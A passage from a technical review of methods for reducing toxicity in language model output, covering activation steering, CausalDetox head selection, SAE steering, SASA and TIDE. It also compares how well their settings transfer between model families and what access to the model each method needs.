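The 256 neurons account for 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, the model Lee and colleagues studied, but only 2 to 17 percent in the other models. The larger set contains every neuron that contributes less toxicity after DPO. Some of these neurons point in the toxic direction and become less active, while others, which the earlier study did not consider, point away from it and become more active. Lee and colleagues had also described DPO's change as an offset spread over many layers, so the two studies agree on a good deal.

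An edit can imitate this pattern without DPO training. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55 percent of the MLP neurons by 1 percent each, lowering those of neurons that point in the toxic direction and raising those of neurons that point away from it. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's toxicity to 0.241, the same as DPO, whereas subtracting a probe direction at the last layer only lowered it to 0.335. The spread-out edit also made the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlap less with the real text (0.196 instead of 0.225). AURA may work for a similar reason, because it also damps a very large number of neurons, most of them only slightly.

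Both studies of DPO measure a neuron's toxicity by its contribution to a direction found at the last layer. This measure gives little weight to a neuron that acts indirectly, by changing what a later layer does. Yang and colleagues found the largest reductions in later layers, but acknowledge that this may partly reflect where they trained the probe.

### Early, middle or late layers?

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, tested the effect of depth by editing one layer of Mistral-7B at a time. Edits to early and middle layers hardly changed toxicity, and the last layer gave the largest reduction. Each edit removes part of the hidden state that lies along a few toxic directions:

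h′ = h − βPh

P projects the hidden state onto those directions, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that part to remove. To find the directions, Singh and colleagues collected toxic tokens from the model's own output and computed how a small change in the final hidden state would affect each token's log probability. For a toxic token y, this gradient is

g = w_y − Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ

where w is a token's output vector and p its probability. The directions therefore mostly separate swearwords from the words that the model would use on average. Removing them just before the logits works much like a soft word filter, so the last layer has an advantage with this method. The paper describes finding the directions only at the last layer, and if the test of other layers reused them, those layers had little chance to do well.

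The last-layer edit lowered Mistral-7B's average Detoxify score from 50.4 to 31.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, but raised perplexity from 7.7 to 9.2. Smaller edits spread over several layers lowered the score almost as much, to 32.7, and raised perplexity only to 8.5. Strengthening the edit only when a classifier predicted toxicity gave the lowest score, 28.6, with a perplexity of 8.6. Some continuations show the drawback of a late edit. For example, after a prompt that calls someone ignorant and breaks off at "i take", the edited model wrote "gun" and then started to discuss curse words.

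On GPT-2 Medium, the same method lowered the score only from 54.3 to 53.9. Singh and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the capacity for this kind of control, but Yang and colleagues lowered the same model's Detoxify score from 0.545 to 0.310 on the same prompts by subtracting a probe direction at the last layer. The model and layer can evidently support a strong edit, so the choice of directions or the steering strength more likely explains the small drop. SAE steering worked well near the middle of Gemma-2-2B, so the last layer is not always the best place to edit.

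### Choosing a layer in practice

Because no depth works best for every method, engineers usually try several. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing the layer on held-out validation data as typical. The fixed-layer baseline in *Where to Steer* (2026) tries every layer and keeps the one with the largest average effect. In a 32-layer model, that takes 32 tests at each strength for a single edit. Editing three layers at once gives 4,960 possible combinations.

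A cheaper option is to rank the layers by how well their hidden states separate the two kinds of text. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, found this to be an unreliable guide. They steered models toward traits such as conscientiousness and measured the average probability of the matching answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, in percent:

| Choice of layers | One layer | Three layers |
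|---|---|---|
| No steering | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Random | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Best separation | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| TopoSteer, standard version | 64.9 | 61.1 |
| TopoSteer, directions only | 71.8 | 79.7 |

Steering the layers with the best separation gave worse results than steering randomly chosen layers or not steering at all. On Llama-3B, however, steering one layer chosen this way helped, raising the probability from 66.7 to 72.8 percent.

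TopoSteer takes the difference between the two hidden states in each pair of examples, the same vectors that ordinary steering averages. It treats each difference as a point, connects the points with the shortest possible network of lines, and ranks layers with longer networks higher. The directions-only version first scales every difference to the same length. The large gap between the two versions on Qwen2.5-3B weakens the case for replacing validation data with TopoSteer, because an engineer would need that data to choose between them. Nguyen and colleagues did not test toxicity.

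The best layer can also depend on the prompt. The main method in *Where to Steer* trains a predictor that picks a layer for each prompt, and *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* ranks the layers for each prompt and also chooses how many to edit. Both methods learn from tests of individual layers on training prompts, so they still need a layer sweep, but only before deployment.

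### Reading toxicity is easier than finding its source

Probe accuracy and the separation between toxic and non-toxic activations are both poor guides to which layer to edit, because the model may not use the information that a probe finds. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains a probe at each of a model's 34 layers, on hidden states averaged over the tokens of a response. Even perfect accuracy at one layer would not show that the layer produces toxic text.

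Suppose one attention head detects insults in the prompt, and later layers use its output only to track the topic. A second head makes swearwords more likely. Insulting prompts often lead to insulting replies, so both heads are active on the same texts, and a probe could be equally accurate on either. Silencing the first head would not change the probability of a swearword, but silencing the second would lower it unless other heads compensated. A component can therefore contribute to toxicity even when removing it has little effect.

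Changing each of 1,024 heads in turn and scoring the resulting text takes a lot of computing time, so researchers look for ways to estimate each head's effect from recorded activations.

### CausalDetox

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, propose such an estimate for attention heads. They start from inference-time intervention (ITI), a method that Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2023 to make models more truthful. ITI trains a probe on every head, selects the heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a vector to each selected head's output z:

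z′ = z + α · s · v

For detoxification, v is the head's mean output on non-toxic texts minus its mean output on toxic texts, so adding v with a positive α moves the head's output away from toxicity. One sentence in the paper swaps the two labels, which would reverse the direction, but the appendix confirms the direction given here. The factor s is the standard deviation of the head's output along v, so heads whose output normally varies more get a larger edit.

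CausalDetox keeps this edit but selects the heads by their probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). For a feature Z that is either present (1) or absent (0):

PNS = P(text toxic if Z = 1, and non-toxic if Z = 0)

Of 100 hypothetical prompts, 30 would produce toxic text only if the feature were present, 20 would produce it either way, and 50 would never produce it. The PNS is 0.30, because the feature determines whether the text is toxic for 30 of the 100 prompts.

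Wang and colleagues don't measure these two outcomes for each head. They estimate a lower bound on the logarithm of the PNS from texts that the model has read. First, a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data, reduces the outputs of all heads for text i to 32 numbers, cᵢ. These stand for influences that the heads share, such as topic and style. Next, a linear model predicts the toxicity label y from one head's output and these shared influences:

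y = β₀ + β · z + γ · c + noise with variance σ²

With aᵢ = β · (zᵢ − z̄) for the head's part of the prediction and bᵢ = γ · (cᵢ − c̄) for the shared part, where z̄ and c̄ are averages, the head's score is

score = (1 / 2σ²) · Σᵢ (aᵢ² + 2aᵢbᵢ)

The term in brackets equals (aᵢ + bᵢ)² − bᵢ². The score therefore measures how much the head adds to what the shared influences predict alone. A head that only reflects the topic should score low, even if a probe on it is accurate.

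The estimate depends on strong assumptions. The label has to depend linearly on the head's output, with normally distributed noise, even though it can only be 0 or 1. The 32 numbers have to capture everything that affects both the head and the label. The logarithm of a probability can't be above zero, but this sum usually is, so engineers can use the score to rank heads but not to find the actual probability. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have fully identified the causes inside the model, and they rely on separate experiments for support.

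In the main experiment, they steered 36 heads of LLaMA-3-8B at α = 5 (the settings differ between models). The examples came from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written toxic and non-toxic statements, and another language model had paraphrased each statement once politely and once offensively. In a second experiment, they switched heads off without adding any vector. The table gives average Detoxify scores, with perplexity in brackets:

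| Selection of 36 heads | Steered | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 (13.0) | 0.250 (13.0) |
| Most accurate probes | 0.208 (19.4) | 0.239 (30.5) |
| Highest PNS scores | 0.183 (13.0) | 0.209 (16.1) |

Switching heads off tests whether they cause toxicity, and the results favour the PNS ranking. Toxicity fell steadily as Wang and colleagues removed 6, 12, 24 and 36 of the heads with the highest PNS scores. Removing the 12 heads with the most accurate probes raised toxicity slightly, to 0.258, as expected if some of them only detect toxicity. But about 84 percent of the toxicity remained without the 36 top PNS heads, so they are not strictly necessary for toxic text. Other components either produce most of it or can do so when these heads are removed.

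PNS selection gave lower toxicity than probe selection in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. The gaps ranged from 0.01 to 0.05, and several were smaller than the variation between the two halves of the data. On the larger Vicuna-13B, steering had almost no effect, lowering toxicity from 0.213 to 0.204 at the best of four settings. The PNS ranking takes about 6 seconds and the probes about 27, but recording the activations takes about an hour of GPU time in either case.

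A variant builds a separate vector for each prompt from the 256 most similar example pairs. It lowered toxicity on ToxiGen to 0.173, at a perplexity of 14.8. With the same procedure on random heads, toxicity was 0.245, so the choice of heads clearly matters. In another control, Wang and colleagues shuffled the non-toxic texts among the pairs, and toxicity rose back to 0.248. They conclude that the matching of the pairs is essential. But by the paper's own formula, shuffling the retrieved texts should not change the average of the differences, so something else must have changed as well.

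The human evaluation used 60 prompts, 20 from each dataset, with one LLaMA-3-8B output per prompt for each method. Two raters, who didn't know which method produced each output, marked it as toxic or not. The average toxicity rating was 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with probe-selected heads and 0.184 with PNS-selected heads. The order matches the automatic scores, but the two selection methods differ by about one output in 60. Both raters were authors of the paper. An average of 120 yes-or-no ratings has to be a multiple of 1/120, and none of the three reported averages is, so some ratings may be missing.

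Wang and colleagues also used the PNS score as a training objective, fine-tuning the selected heads to concentrate toxicity in them. Training 18 heads this way lowered toxicity on ToxiGen to 0.220 without steering, and training 36 heads and adding steering lowered it to 0.169.

### Which hidden states should the vector come from?

The gap between reading and producing toxicity also affects how to compute a steering vector. Most vectors come from finished examples of a behaviour, but a hidden state after an insult may mainly record that an insult has occurred. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested whether hidden states from just before the behaviour work better. They steered three instruction-tuned models to mention a topic, adopt a style, refuse, or write readable nonsense, and changed only the source of the vector. The table gives the average success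 rates:

| Text used to compute the vector | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source for the steering vector was the last token of the prompt, which contained no example of the behaviour. At that point, the model has processed the request and is about to respond. Answers alone did worst, although they clearly show the behaviour. The reported rates come from the best layers and strengths in a large search, so an engineer should expect lower rates from settings chosen in advance. The last token still did better than the answers when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate validation questions.

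Ye and colleagues improved the vectors further by subtracting the hidden states of one text from those of another. The first text contains only a question and the first words of an answer. The second puts an instruction and examples of the behaviour before the same question and words. Because both texts end at the same point, the difference mainly reflects the instruction and the examples. For averaged vectors on Gemma-2-9B-IT, this method had a success rate of 0.863, compared with 0.601 for an ordinary difference between positive and negative examples.

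These experiments did not include toxicity, but several detoxification methods also use finished texts. DeStein computes its vectors from them, and SASA fits its classifier to finished comments. Toxification Reversal is closer to the matched subtraction, because it compares the same text after a toxic and a polite prefix, just before the next token. DeStein's large reductions in toxicity show that finished texts can still work. Ye and colleagues' explanation for styles may also apply here. Partway through a text, the model is also preparing to continue in the same style, so a hidden state from the middle of a rude text may encode both the rudeness so far and the rudeness to come.

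## Why are the settings tuned for each model family?

A steering vector, layer and strength that work in one model often fail in another. Saglam and Kalogerias criticize steering methods for this, saying the methods rely on intervention points or learned components that engineers must tune "per model family". The claim is largely right, but the two works they cite support it poorly.

One is the SASA paper, and the other is a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues on the diversity of toxic samples. SASA always reads the final hidden state, so there is no layer to search for. Saglam and Kalogerias later chose SASA and RAD for their tests on newer models because the two methods "transfer cleanly across architectures". Elsewhere, they list Zhao and colleagues' method among those that change a model's weights.

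Their own experiments are better evidence. They ran six earlier methods on GPT-2 Large, but only two of them, SASA and RAD, on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, because the other four relied on parts built for GPT-2. For example, the two helper models in DExperts need the same vocabulary as the model they correct. Toxification Reversal involves no training, so the obstacle was probably its code, which has to intercept the attention heads' outputs in one particular implementation.

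SASA "transfers cleanly" only in the sense that its procedure runs on any model whose final hidden state is accessible. An engineer still has to refit the classifier for each model, and the result can be weak, as it was on Qwen3-4B.

### What carries over to a new model

The procedure always carries over, and so does most of the labelled data. The fitted parts don't, and some settings can only be found by testing:

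| Method | Carries over | Has to be computed again | Has to be found by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means steering | Labelled texts | Steering vector | Layer, strength |
| DeStein | Procedure for making pairs | Example texts, vectors, probes | Strength |
| CausalDetox | Paired texts | Head scores, vectors | Number of heads, strength |
| SAE steering | List of toxic words | SAE, choice of toxic features | Layer, feature, strength |
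| SASA | Labelled comments | Classifier | β |
| TIDE | Toxicity scorer | Nothing | Size of the random shifts, number of samples, step size |

DeStein is the exception for data, because it works best with toxic texts that the model itself has written.

To test how much the choice of texts matters within one model, Wang and colleagues computed CausalDetox's vectors for LLaMA-3-8B from ToxiGen and applied them to prompts from two other datasets. Toxicity was 0.216 on Implicit Hate and 0.363 on ParaDetox, compared with 0.214 and 0.364 for vectors computed from those datasets. The choice mattered more for Mistral-7B, whose toxicity on ParaDetox fell from 0.310 to 0.280 with the ToxiGen vectors and to 0.248 with ParaDetox's own. Vectors can therefore work fairly well on a dataset other than the one they were computed from. Moving them to another model is harder because hidden states differ in width,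 coordinates and scale.

### Width and coordinates

The simplest obstacle to reusing a steering vector across models is that their hidden states differ in width. A hidden state has 1,280 numbers in GPT-2 Large, 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a vector made for one of these models can't be added to the hidden state of another.

A steering vector can fail to transfer even between models of equal width, because a model's internal coordinates are arbitrary. Suppose model A has hidden states of two numbers and represents toxicity along (1, 0) and medicine along (0, 1). Model B is a copy of A with the two numbers swapped in every hidden state and the weights that read and write them adjusted to match. B produces the same output as A for every prompt, but its toxicity direction is (0, 1). The steering vector (−2, 0), which reduces toxicity in A, would make B write less about medicine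 and leave its toxicity unchanged.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) states that any invertible change of coordinates at a layer leaves the network's function unchanged if the later layers undo it. Two separately trained models start from different random weights, and ordinary training doesn't push them toward the same coordinates. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, yet a vector from one is meaningless in the other. The numbering of heads is just as arbitrary, so a list of toxic heads doesn't carry over either.

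Fine-tuned models are a different case because they start from their base model's weights and usually stay close to them. Goyal and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B to steer the chat version, whose average toxicity was 0.31 without steering. At steering strengths from 0.5 to 2.5, toxicity fell by 0.03 to 0.13 at layer 10 and by 0.06 to 0.19 at layer 20. The lowest toxicity at layer 20 was about 0.12, close to the 0.11 that the same method reached on the base model. The lowest at layer 10 was about 0.18, so the better layer may change even between a base model and its chat version.

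### Scale

Third, model families differ in the length, or norm, of their hidden states. An edit of length 5 is 25 percent of a hidden state of norm 20, but 2.5 percent of one of norm 200. Layers rescale their input before processing it, so an edit's relative size matters more than its absolute size. The same α can therefore have a drastic effect in one model and a negligible effect in another.

Real models differ by much more than a factor of ten. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three instruction-tuned models for truthfulness and sentiment, at a layer a little before the middle of each network. They made the length of the edit a fixed fraction of the hidden state's norm. To compare directions fairly, they also measured a side effect, the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences (a Kullback–Leibler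 divergence). The table shows the reference strengths for truthfulness, with the edit's length calculated from the approximate norms:

| Model | Norm of hidden state | Edit as a fraction of the norm | Length of edit | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0013 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.0020 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 40,000 | 0.01 | 400 | 0.0020 |

Edits of length 1, 4 and 400 disturbed the three models about equally. Scaling the edits by the norm explains the difference between LLaMA and Qwen, but Gemma still needed a fraction of the norm ten times smaller. At a fraction of 0.1, the side effect on Gemma was about 100 times larger.

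Variance measurements in the same paper suggest why. Among texts of the same class, each number in the hidden state has an average variance of about 0.01 in LLaMA and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. Summing over LLaMA's 4,096 numbers and Gemma's 3,840, then taking the square root, gives a typical distance from the average hidden state of about 6 in LLaMA and 4,000 to 5,000 in Gemma. This distance is more than 60 percent of the norm in LLaMA but only 10 to 13 percent in Gemma. Most of a Gemma hidden state's length would then come from a part that all texts share, so the norm greatly overstates how much the states vary. The two edits are much more alike relative to the typical distance, at about 16 percent of it in LLaMA and 8 to 10 percent in Gemma.

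Settings can be much more portable between models when they are expressed in each model's own units. Sadeghi and Becker found this for their probes, which have nearly the same form as SASA's classifier. One setting controls how strongly the probe corrects for variation within each class. Its best raw value differed between LLaMA and Gemma by a factor of more than 100,000, but as a multiple of each model's average variance, the best value was between about 0.3 and 3 in all three models.

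SASA also depends on the scale of the hidden states, even though it doesn't edit them. Its margins are distances, so they grow with the hidden states. In the earlier example with "energy", "himself" and a swearword, SASA lowered the swearword's probability from 3.5 to 0.3 percent. If every distance were ten times smaller, the converted margins would be almost equal, and the swearword's probability would fall only to 2.4 percent. If every distance were ten times larger, "energy" would get nearly the whole bonus, and the harmless "himself" would fall from 26 to 0.3 percent. The same β can therefore be too weak for one model and too strict for another. Dividing each model's margins by their standard deviation before converting them would remove this difference in scale. It might also show whether small margins caused SASA's weak result on Qwen3-4B.

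### One setting on four models

CausalDetox provides the most direct evidence on toxicity, because Wang and colleagues applied the same settings to several models of similar size. The table shows the results on ParaDetox when they steered 18 heads at a strength of 5. Each pair of numbers gives the value without and with steering, and the fluency grades run from 0 to 2:

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
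|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.475 → 0.386 | 13.00 → 13.25 | 1.47 → 1.28 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.387 → 0.348 | 12.88 → 13.90 | 1.78 → 1.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.310 → 0.046 | 9.42 → 71.76 | 1.83 → 0.30 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.456 → 0.416 | 12.19 → 12.47 | 1.97 → 1.98 |

Mistral-7B has by far the lowest toxicity, but only because its output is mostly gibberish. Vicuna-7B stays fluent and improves by about 10 percent. Qwen-7B improves by 9 percent and shows no damage, so it could probably tolerate a stronger edit. Each model computed the perplexity of its own text, so the perplexities are comparable only within a row.

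Wang and colleagues describe 18 or 36 heads at a strength of 5 as the best setting "across all architectures", but the Mistral row contradicts this. For the main results, they steered 36 heads in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-7B, 18 in Vicuna-7B and 5 in Mistral-7B, all at a strength of 5. On ToxiGen, however, the main result for Vicuna-7B matches the test with 36 heads. They also write that more heads consistently helped Vicuna-7B, but on ParaDetox its toxicity fell from 0.376 with 10 heads to 0.348 with 18, then rose to 0.358 with 36.

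The models also respond differently when the settings change. With 18 heads, Mistral-7B was still fluent at a strength of 2 (toxicity 0.289, perplexity 9.47), so it must lose fluency between 2 and 5. LLaMA-3-8B deteriorated more gradually. Doubling the strength lowered its toxicity to 0.298 with 18 heads, at a perplexity of 14.53, and to 0.226 with 36 heads, at a perplexity of 21.88. Qwen-7B did best with 36 heads at a strength of 5, where its toxicity was 0.381. Steering 72 heads at a strength of 10 raised its toxicity to 0.439, almost the unsteered level. An engineer who tuned on LLaMA-3-8B would expect stronger edits to reduce both toxicity and fluency, but on Qwen-7B would lose fluency without reducing toxicity.

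Mistral-7B collapsed on more than one dataset. With the same 18 heads and strength of 5, its perplexity was 38 on Implicit Hate and 27 on ToxiGen, compared with 13 to 15 for LLaMA-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. Some of the other breakdowns depended on the dataset. LLaMA-3-8B with 18 heads at a strength of 10 had a perplexity of 36 on Implicit Hate but only about 14 on the other two datasets. The best setting therefore depends partly on the texts and prompts, and comparing models on a single dataset would exaggerate the effect of the model family.

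CausalDetox's edit, α · s · v, includes the standard deviation of the head's output along v, s, which is meant to correct for scale. If v has length 1, as in the original ITI method, a strength of 5 moves every head's output by five standard deviations in any model. In that case, differences in scale could not explain the collapse, and the likelier causes would be how many of the selected heads push in the same direction and how strongly the later layers react. But CausalDetox's formula defines v as the raw difference in means. If a model's head outputs were twice as large, both s and v would double, and the edit would be four times as long. Taken literally, the formula makes the method more sensitive to scale than plain steering. Reporting the length of each edit relative to the head's normal output would show which explanation is right.

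These results also suggest that the settings need tuning for each separately trained model, not just for each family, though less so for its fine-tuned versions. Vicuna is fine-tuned from an earlier generation of Llama than LLaMA-3-8B, and Wang and colleagues chose different numbers of heads for the two. The setting of 18 heads and a strength of 5 didn't even carry over to the larger Vicuna-13B, where it lowered toxicity only from 0.2127 to 0.2122.

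### Translating vectors between models

If two models represent the same concepts in different coordinates, a map between the coordinates should convert a steering vector for one model into a steering vector for the other. Researchers have tried this with some success, though mostly for behaviours other than toxicity.

The one test on toxicity stayed within the GPT-2 family. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found that models of the same family often arrange their token vectors in similar ways. In two such models, the vectors for "police" and "cops" would have roughly the same angle between them, even if the vectors themselves have different widths. Their method, Emb2Emb, uses this similarity in three steps:

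1. Take the output vectors of the same tokens in both models.
2. Find the matrix A that best turns the first model's vectors into the second's, by least squares.
3. Multiply the first model's steering vector v by A and steer the second model with αAv.

Step 2 needs no examples of toxic text. On the 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the translated vectors mostly reduced toxicity about as much as the target model's own vectors. But the translation wasn't perfect. The tokens closest to the vector translated from GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Medium included some insults, but also a pair of dollar signs and a row of semicolons.

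Lee, Weber and colleagues still had to change the strength, using 20 for GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large but only 4 for GPT-2 XL. Translating a vector therefore removes the need to find a new direction, but the strength still has to be tuned. Emb2Emb also requires the two models to share many tokens, which is easy within a family but harder between families. In the Gemma 2 family, the arrangement of tokens differed a lot between model sizes, which makes token vectors a less promising basis for translation.

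Fitting the map to hidden states instead of token vectors may avoid this problem. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned such a map between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and used it to transfer vectors that change the language of the model's answers. Probes they transferred from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter one were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. SAEs did not transfer without additional training, plausibly because small errors in the map affect all of an SAE's thousands of directions and thresholds at once.

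Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also steer large models with vectors from small ones, but their formula contains a questionable term. They fit a map of the form Ah + p, where p is a constant offset, and apply the whole map to the steering vector: v′ = Av + p. The offset belongs in a map between hidden states, but a steering vector is a difference between two hidden states, so the offset should cancel:

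(Ah₁ + p) − (Ah₂ + p) = A(h₁ − h₂)

Sadeghi and Becker leave out the offset p because it would push the target model in some direction even when the steering vector is zero.

Sadeghi and Becker's experiment is the most relevant to differences between model families, because they translated directions between LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. They fitted linear maps on 12,800 neutral texts and tested all six ordered pairs of models on truthfulness and sentiment. A translated steering vector had 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target model's own vector, and a translated probe kept 81 to 91 percent of the target probe's advantage over chance. The maps fitted texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, so better maps might raise these figures.

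Steering vectors and probes also have to be translated differently from one model to another. If every activation in model B is ten times as large as the corresponding activation in model A, a steering vector from A must be ten times longer to have the same effect in B, while a probe's weights must be a tenth as large to give the same score. In general, the steering vector is multiplied by the matrix that maps A's activations to B's, and the probe's weights are multiplied by the transpose of the matrix that maps B's activations to A's.

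SASA's classifier is a probe, so by analogy it might translate between model families better than a steering vector would. But there is little reason to translate it, because refitting the classifier only requires running the comments through the new model.

Murphy and Brostow found that a rotation captures most of the difference in coordinates between language models. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Across five families, the rotated directions achieved 92 percent of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map. A rotation preserves angles, so this suggests that the angles between word directions are similar in different models. Toxicity is broader than a single word, but a rotation might also transfer a vector that mainly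 suppresses swearwords from one model to another.

For detoxification, translating a steering vector from one model family to another currently saves little work. Learning a map between families requires running thousands of texts through both models, while making a new steering vector requires running only a few hundred labelled sentences through one. Translation is more useful when the original vector took a lot of work to find, for example through a long search of SAE features.

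### TIDE's settings

Saglam and Kalogerias present TIDE as free of assumptions about the architecture, and it does need no vector, classifier or layer. It still needs settings for each model, since it works by shifting the prompt's embeddings, and these also differ in scale:

| Setting | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 2-2B | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the random shifts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
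| Number of random shifts per step | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Step size | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The step size varies by a factor of five and the size of the shifts by a factor of ten. A fourth setting, the minimum cosine similarity between the shifted and original embeddings, was 0.2 for every model. One value may have been enough because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of the embedding vectors.

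Saglam and Kalogerias first tuned the settings on GPT-2, testing six shift sizes, three sample counts and seven step sizes on about 100 very toxic prompts. For each other model, they rescaled this grid by the average length of the model's token embeddings divided by the square root of the embedding width, then searched again. The rescaling narrows the search range but evidently doesn't predict the best values, since each model still needed its own search. TIDE's advantages over steering are that it has nothing to fit and that the same settings worked on all three benchmarks.

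### What retuning costs

For CausalDetox, testing the settings takes much more GPU time than recording the activations, which takes an hour. Wang and colleagues report three to eight GPU hours per experiment, and they tried six combinations of heads and strength per model on ParaDetox. At that rate, testing one model takes roughly 20 to 50 GPU hours.

A smaller test set would greatly reduce the GPU time. Steered generation took 2.7 seconds per prompt, so 500 prompts would take about 23 minutes per setting. Six settings plus the recording would need a little over three GPU hours, while a full search over 32 layers and five strengths would take about 60 GPU hours at the same speed. Close settings would be harder to tell apart with fewer prompts, but a failure like Mistral-7B's would still be easy to see.

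Refitting SASA probably takes less compute than most of these searches. Roughly 500,000 comments are enough for its classifier, or 35 million tokens if they average 70 tokens each. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, or 5.6 × 10¹⁷ in total, which an Nvidia A100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed would finish in about 75 minutes. Testing a few values of β adds to that time.

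TIDE needs no training, but tuning its settings requires a large search. The grid has 6 × 3 × 7 = 126 combinations. With 100 prompts and an average of about ten continuations per step, running one step for every combination and prompt means generating and scoring roughly 130,000 continuations, and TIDE often takes several steps. Saglam and Kalogerias scored toxicity using the Perspective API with an increased quota, so anyone who tunes TIDE for a new model after the service closes will need another scorer.

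The effort required varies most for SAE steering, because it depends on whether someone has already trained a suitable SAE. Goyal and colleagues chose GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B mainly because public SAEs existed for them. As of 2026, there are also public collections for Gemma 3 (Gemma Scope 2), Llama-3.1-8B (Llama Scope) and Qwen models (Qwen-Scope). Each SAE is trained for one layer of one model, so a family's collection may not cover every model size. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B can't take the wider hidden states of Gemma-2-9B as input.

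Even when a model has a public SAE, an engineer has to search for the toxic features again, because feature numbers apply only to the SAE they came from. Without a public SAE, the engineer has to train one, as Härle and colleagues did for Llama-3-8B, or further train one from a related model. A plain steering vector usually takes less work than either, because it needs only the labelled texts and a search for the layer and strength.

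## What access to the model does each method need?

Someone who downloads a model's weights can read and change every number the model computes. A customer of a hosted model can usually only send and receive text, and so can't use activation steering, SAE steering or SASA.

### Six levels of access

From least to most, the levels of access are:

1. Text: send a prompt and receive a continuation.
2. Output probabilities: see or adjust the scores of candidate tokens before the model draws one.
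3. Input embeddings: send vectors in place of the prompt's words.
4. Reading hidden states.
5. Writing hidden states.
6. Gradients or weights: compute how a change inside the network would affect the output, or change the network itself.

The order is only approximate because TIDE and RAD need different kinds of access. TIDE has to send embeddings, RAD uses the output probabilities, and neither method does both.

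The table below sorts the main methods into these levels. It includes SWAI, a simple method that favours words typical of a chosen kind of text (An, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*).

| Method | Access during generation | Extra parts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text | None |
| Checking the output and trying again | Text | Toxicity scorer |
| Word filter | Output probabilities | List of words |
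| SWAI | Output probabilities | Word scores computed from labelled texts |
| RAD | Output probabilities | Trained reward model |
| DExperts | Output probabilities | Two trained language models |
| TIDE | Input embeddings | Toxicity scorer |
| SASA | Output probabilities, reading hidden states | Classifier fitted to labelled comments |
| Difference-in-means steering | Writing hidden states | Vector computed from labelled texts |
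| DeStein, CausalDetox | Writing hidden states | Paired texts, probes or head scores |
| Toxification Reversal | Reading and writing hidden states | A toxic and a polite prefix |
| ARGRE | Reading and writing hidden states | Paired texts, reward model |
| SAE steering | Writing hidden states, and reading them if the edit is conditional | Trained SAE, list of toxic features |
| PPLM | Gradients, writing hidden states | Classifier |
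| Fine-tuning, DPO | Weights and gradients, before generation | Training texts or pairs of answers |

Preparing a method can take more access than running it. An engineer has to read a model's hidden states to compute a steering vector, but anyone who can modify that model's hidden states can then use the vector. Finding toxic features requires a full SAE, but constant steering needs only one decoder vector. Per-input and per-token steering also need one encoder row for each chosen feature. SCAR and SRE need the full SAE during generation as well.

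### How code edits a hidden state

Most steering code uses a hook, a function that runs each time a chosen layer finishes its computation. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, passes the layer's output to the hook. If the hook returns a new value, the next layer receives that value instead of the original. Constant steering takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
def steer(layer, inputs, output):
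    return output + alpha * v

handle = model.model.layers[15].register_forward_hook(steer)
model.generate(**prompt)
handle.remove()
```

Python counts from zero, so `layers[15]` is the sixteenth layer. In some models, a layer returns its hidden states together with other values, and the hook must edit the hidden states and return the other values unchanged. To read a hidden state without editing it, the hook saves a copy and returns nothing.

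This hook steers every token, including those in the prompt. The model normally processes the whole prompt in its first pass and one new token in each later pass, so a hook can leave the prompt unsteered by skipping the first pass.

An edit that is the same at every token also works without a hook. In GPT-2, each MLP ends by adding a learned constant vector to its output. Adding αv to that constant has the same effect as adding αv to the residual stream after the layer. The engineer can save the modified model and run it in any software that supports GPT-2.

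An edit also affects later forward passes, because the altered keys and values that subsequent layers compute for that token stay in the key-value cache. Removing the hook partway through generation prevents new edits but doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones.

### Why hooks are harder to use on a busy server

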